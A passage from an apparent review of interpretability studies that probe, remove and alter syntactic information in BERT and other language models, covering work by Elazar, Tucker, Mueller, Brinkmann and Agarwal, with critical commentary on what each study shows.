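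Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance. The Spearman correlation was about 0.09 (printed as 8.5, apparently on a scale of 100). This figure depends heavily on how one measures the probe's success. For instance, the probe is most accurate on entity types, but always guessing the most common entity label is right 86% of the time. Ranking the properties by the probe's improvement over this kind of guess instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss of word accuracy.

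Neither correlation is strong evidence, because there are only six properties and the procedure removed many more directions for some than for others. The phrase boundary results alone show that an accurate probe at a particular layer doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property there, but not that probe accuracy is generally uninformative.

The researchers then removed properties from one layer at a time and let the later layers run normally. With visible words, removing parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, 41 points more than random removal did. With masked words, layer 3, the layers next to it and layer 12 mattered most. The pipeline paper, which also used visible words, had placed parts of speech earliest.

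These results needn't conflict, because BERT could determine a word's part of speech in early layers and use it in late ones. Later layers can also restore information removed from earlier ones. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. When they removed it from a higher layer, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. Removal at layer 11 may do so much damage partly because BERT has little opportunity to restore the information afterward. Elazar and colleagues therefore overstate what their method shows when they say it reveals which layers are responsible for processing a property.

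### Changing the tree inside BERT

Even a well-controlled removal shows only that BERT needs certain directions, not how it uses them. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tried to replace one syntactic analysis with another and tested whether BERT's predictions changed to match. One of their test sentences is "The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling." The blank should be "were" if the woman saw both, but "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

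The researchers trained structural probes for distance and depth on every layer of a BERT-large model. They also trained non-linear distance probes with two or three layers. To change the analysis, they took the sentence's vectors z at one layer and repeatedly adjusted them to fit a chosen tree:

z ← z − η ∇L(probe(z), tree)

L is the probe's loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to z, and η sets the step size. The researchers used Adam, a refined version of this rule, and kept the weights of both the probe and BERT fixed. When the loss stopped falling, they put the new vectors back into BERT and ran the remaining layers. They repeated the process with the other tree, starting again from the original vectors.

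They tested 243 sentences of this form. With the three-layer distance probe, inserting the tree for "were" at any layer from 4 to 21 raised the probability of plural verbs more than inserting the tree for "was" did. They found a similar effect in 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet [blank] ran." An adverb such as "immediately" fits if the vet ran, while a word like "she" fits if the dog scratched the vet. The choice of tree shifted the predictions in the right direction at layers 5 to 19.

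This is the most direct evidence that BERT uses something like tree distance. General damage to the vectors can't explain it, because both versions alter the same sentence and the predictions move in the direction the grammar requires. A side effect on singular and plural could explain the results for the first set of sentences, but not the choice between adverbs and pronouns in the second. But the evidence covers only two constructions, and most of the sentences combine a small set of words in fixed patterns. The adjusted vectors may also be unlike any that BERT produces from real text.

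Changing the output of the depth probe had no consistent effect. Depth and distance probes both score well on ordinary text, so a good score didn't indicate which representation would influence predictions. The non-linear distance probes worked better than the linear one, which Tucker and colleagues take as a reason to doubt the usual preference for simple probes. That conclusion is fair for interventions, but a complex probe may still learn a task from its labels, which control tasks are meant to detect.

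The same method failed on a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. The researchers used sentences such as "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by "Who was desperate?" The answer could be both groups or only the rich men. Probes could still extract trees from this model, and they found the intended trees in the adjusted vectors, but the model's answers didn't consistently match those trees. The model may not use syntax for such questions. Or it may store the same information in more than one place, so that changing the copy the probe detects leaves another intact. The researchers rightly treat the negative result as suggestive.

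### Agreement neurons in several languages

The shared subspace of mBERT raises the question of whether the model uses the same components in different languages. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) tested this for subject-verb agreement in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. It studied mBERT, the left-to-right multilingual model XGLM, and a separate BERT-like model for each language.

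They intervened on one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single number in a layer's vectors. In "The doctor near the cars [blank] it", the verb should be singular. For each such sentence, the researchers calculated

y = p(wrong verb form) / p(correct verb form)

They then ran the model on the same sentence with "doctors", copied one neuron's value from that run into the original run, and recalculated y. If a neuron carries information about the subject's number, this should make the plural verb more likely. The neuron's effect is

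effect = (y after the change / y before) − 1

In an invented example, "observe" has a probability of 0.02 and "observes" 0.08, so y is 0.25. If copying the neuron's value changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.075, y rises to 0.4 and the effect is 0.6.

Mueller and colleagues compared the 30 most influential neurons for different constructions and languages. In both mBERT and XGLM, English constructions such as "the athlete investigates" and "the manager behind the bikes observes" shared many neurons. These neurons hardly overlapped with those for common word pairs or plausible noun-adjective combinations, so they don't simply respond to words that often occur together.

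The overlap in neurons across languages was greater than chance for all constructions in XGLM, although most of the neurons were specific to one language. In mBERT, the overlap was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase before the verb and other sentences that separate the subject from its verb. The languages are fairly similar and have plenty of training text, which should have made sharing easier to find.

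This weakens the case that mBERT's shared subspace reflects shared processing, but it doesn't contradict Chi and colleagues' findings. A syntactic subspace has many directions, and English and French agreement could use different ones, each spread over many neurons. Limiting the list to 30 neurons also makes the test strict.

Replacing all the neurons at once amounts to changing the subject, which should reverse the verb preference, but in mBERT the effect was often close to zero. Replacing only a selected group of influential neurons had effects in the hundreds. The researchers infer that many other neurons weakly oppose agreement and that behavioural tests underestimate mBERT's sensitivity to syntax. But the large effects could partly come from mixing neuron values from two sentences, which may create combinations that never occur in normal text. A few extreme sentences can also dominate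 an average of ratios. If mBERT's overall agreement preference is this weak, its agreement neurons may be hard to identify reliably in any language.

### Shared grammatical features in larger models

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, therefore worked with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rewrite a model's vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

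x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given word. b is a constant vector, and ε is the part that the sum does not reproduce. The researchers trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and on that of Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

They then trained linear probes for properties such as gender, number and tense in each language, and identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the Llama probes' average score to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to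 64%.

In these tests, Brinkmann and colleagues recorded changes in the probes' output, not in the models' word predictions. The tests therefore measured what the probes rely on, whereas the paper concludes that large language models rely on shared representations. The results show where a linear classifier finds gender or tense, which is much the same kind of evidence as cross-lingual transfer between probes.

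In a translation experiment in English, French, German and Turkish, the researchers set one feature to a multiple of its highest normal value while Llama generated a translation. They then ran the finished translation through the model without any intervention and used a probe to check whether the intended property, such as tense, had changed. Changing one feature was often enough, and it usually didn't affect the other properties they checked, but for some properties it was often not enough.

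The translations changed, so some features found through probes can influence what the model writes. This doesn't show that Llama normally uses them in the same way, since the intervention often required values outside the usual range and sometimes produced nonsense. The researchers observed informally that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the generated text, which is a direct example of a probe and the model using different features. The experiment also concerned properties of individual words, not syntax trees.

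### Comparing 32 models

If probes reveal the structure that models use, one might expect models with better probe scores to do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in 32 open-weight models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and RoBERTa but not BERT or mBERT. They trained the structural probe, its orthogonal variant and a probe that predicts each word's head. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English sentence pairs in 67 test sets. Each pair has an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, and a model succeeds if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability.

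They fitted a straight line to the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

For the structural probe, β₁ was 0.133, so a model with 10 more points of UUAS scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.117). The orthogonal probe gave a similar result, and β₁ was zero for the probe that predicts heads.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 13 areas of grammar separately and found a significant relationship in only one, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to, and only for two of the three probes. They are cautious about this result because a control probe, trained on similarities between word vectors and not on syntax, also predicted accuracy in one area, irregular word forms.

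They also examined whether the probe found the link that seemed most relevant to a particular pair, such as the link between a subject and its verb. In three of four difficult test sets, the probe and the model disagreed about 40 to 60% of the time for most models, meaning that one was right and the other wrong. This doesn't show that their successes are unrelated, because the figure is hard to interpret without the individual success rates. For example, if the probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model prefers the right sentence in 50% of pairs, they must disagree at least 40% of the time, even if the probe succeeds every time the model does.

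Another comparison avoids this problem. For each model and test set, the researchers compared the probe's UUAS on pairs the model got right with its UUAS on pairs the model got wrong. Only eight of the 67 test sets had significantly higher scores for the correct pairs in at least five models.

The study is good evidence against using a probe score to judge which of two models is better at grammar. Its conclusion that probing doesn't predict performance "at all" is a little too strong. For the structural probe, the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for β₁ of about −0.04 to 0.30, so a difference of 10 points in UUAS could still correspond to a difference of up to three points on BLiMP.

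An individual model may still use syntactic structure despite these results. Two models could both depend on the link between subject and verb, represent it well, and do equally well on agreement, while one has a lower UUAS because its adverbial clauses are harder to recover. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the models use the structure, since better training could improve both the vectors and the predictions without one causing the other.

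Agarwal and colleagues say that they made no interventions, and that without a correlation there is nothing to investigate for causality. That doesn't follow, because a comparison between models could easily miss a causal effect within a single model. For example, when Tucker and colleagues changed the tree within a single BERT model, its predictions changed too.
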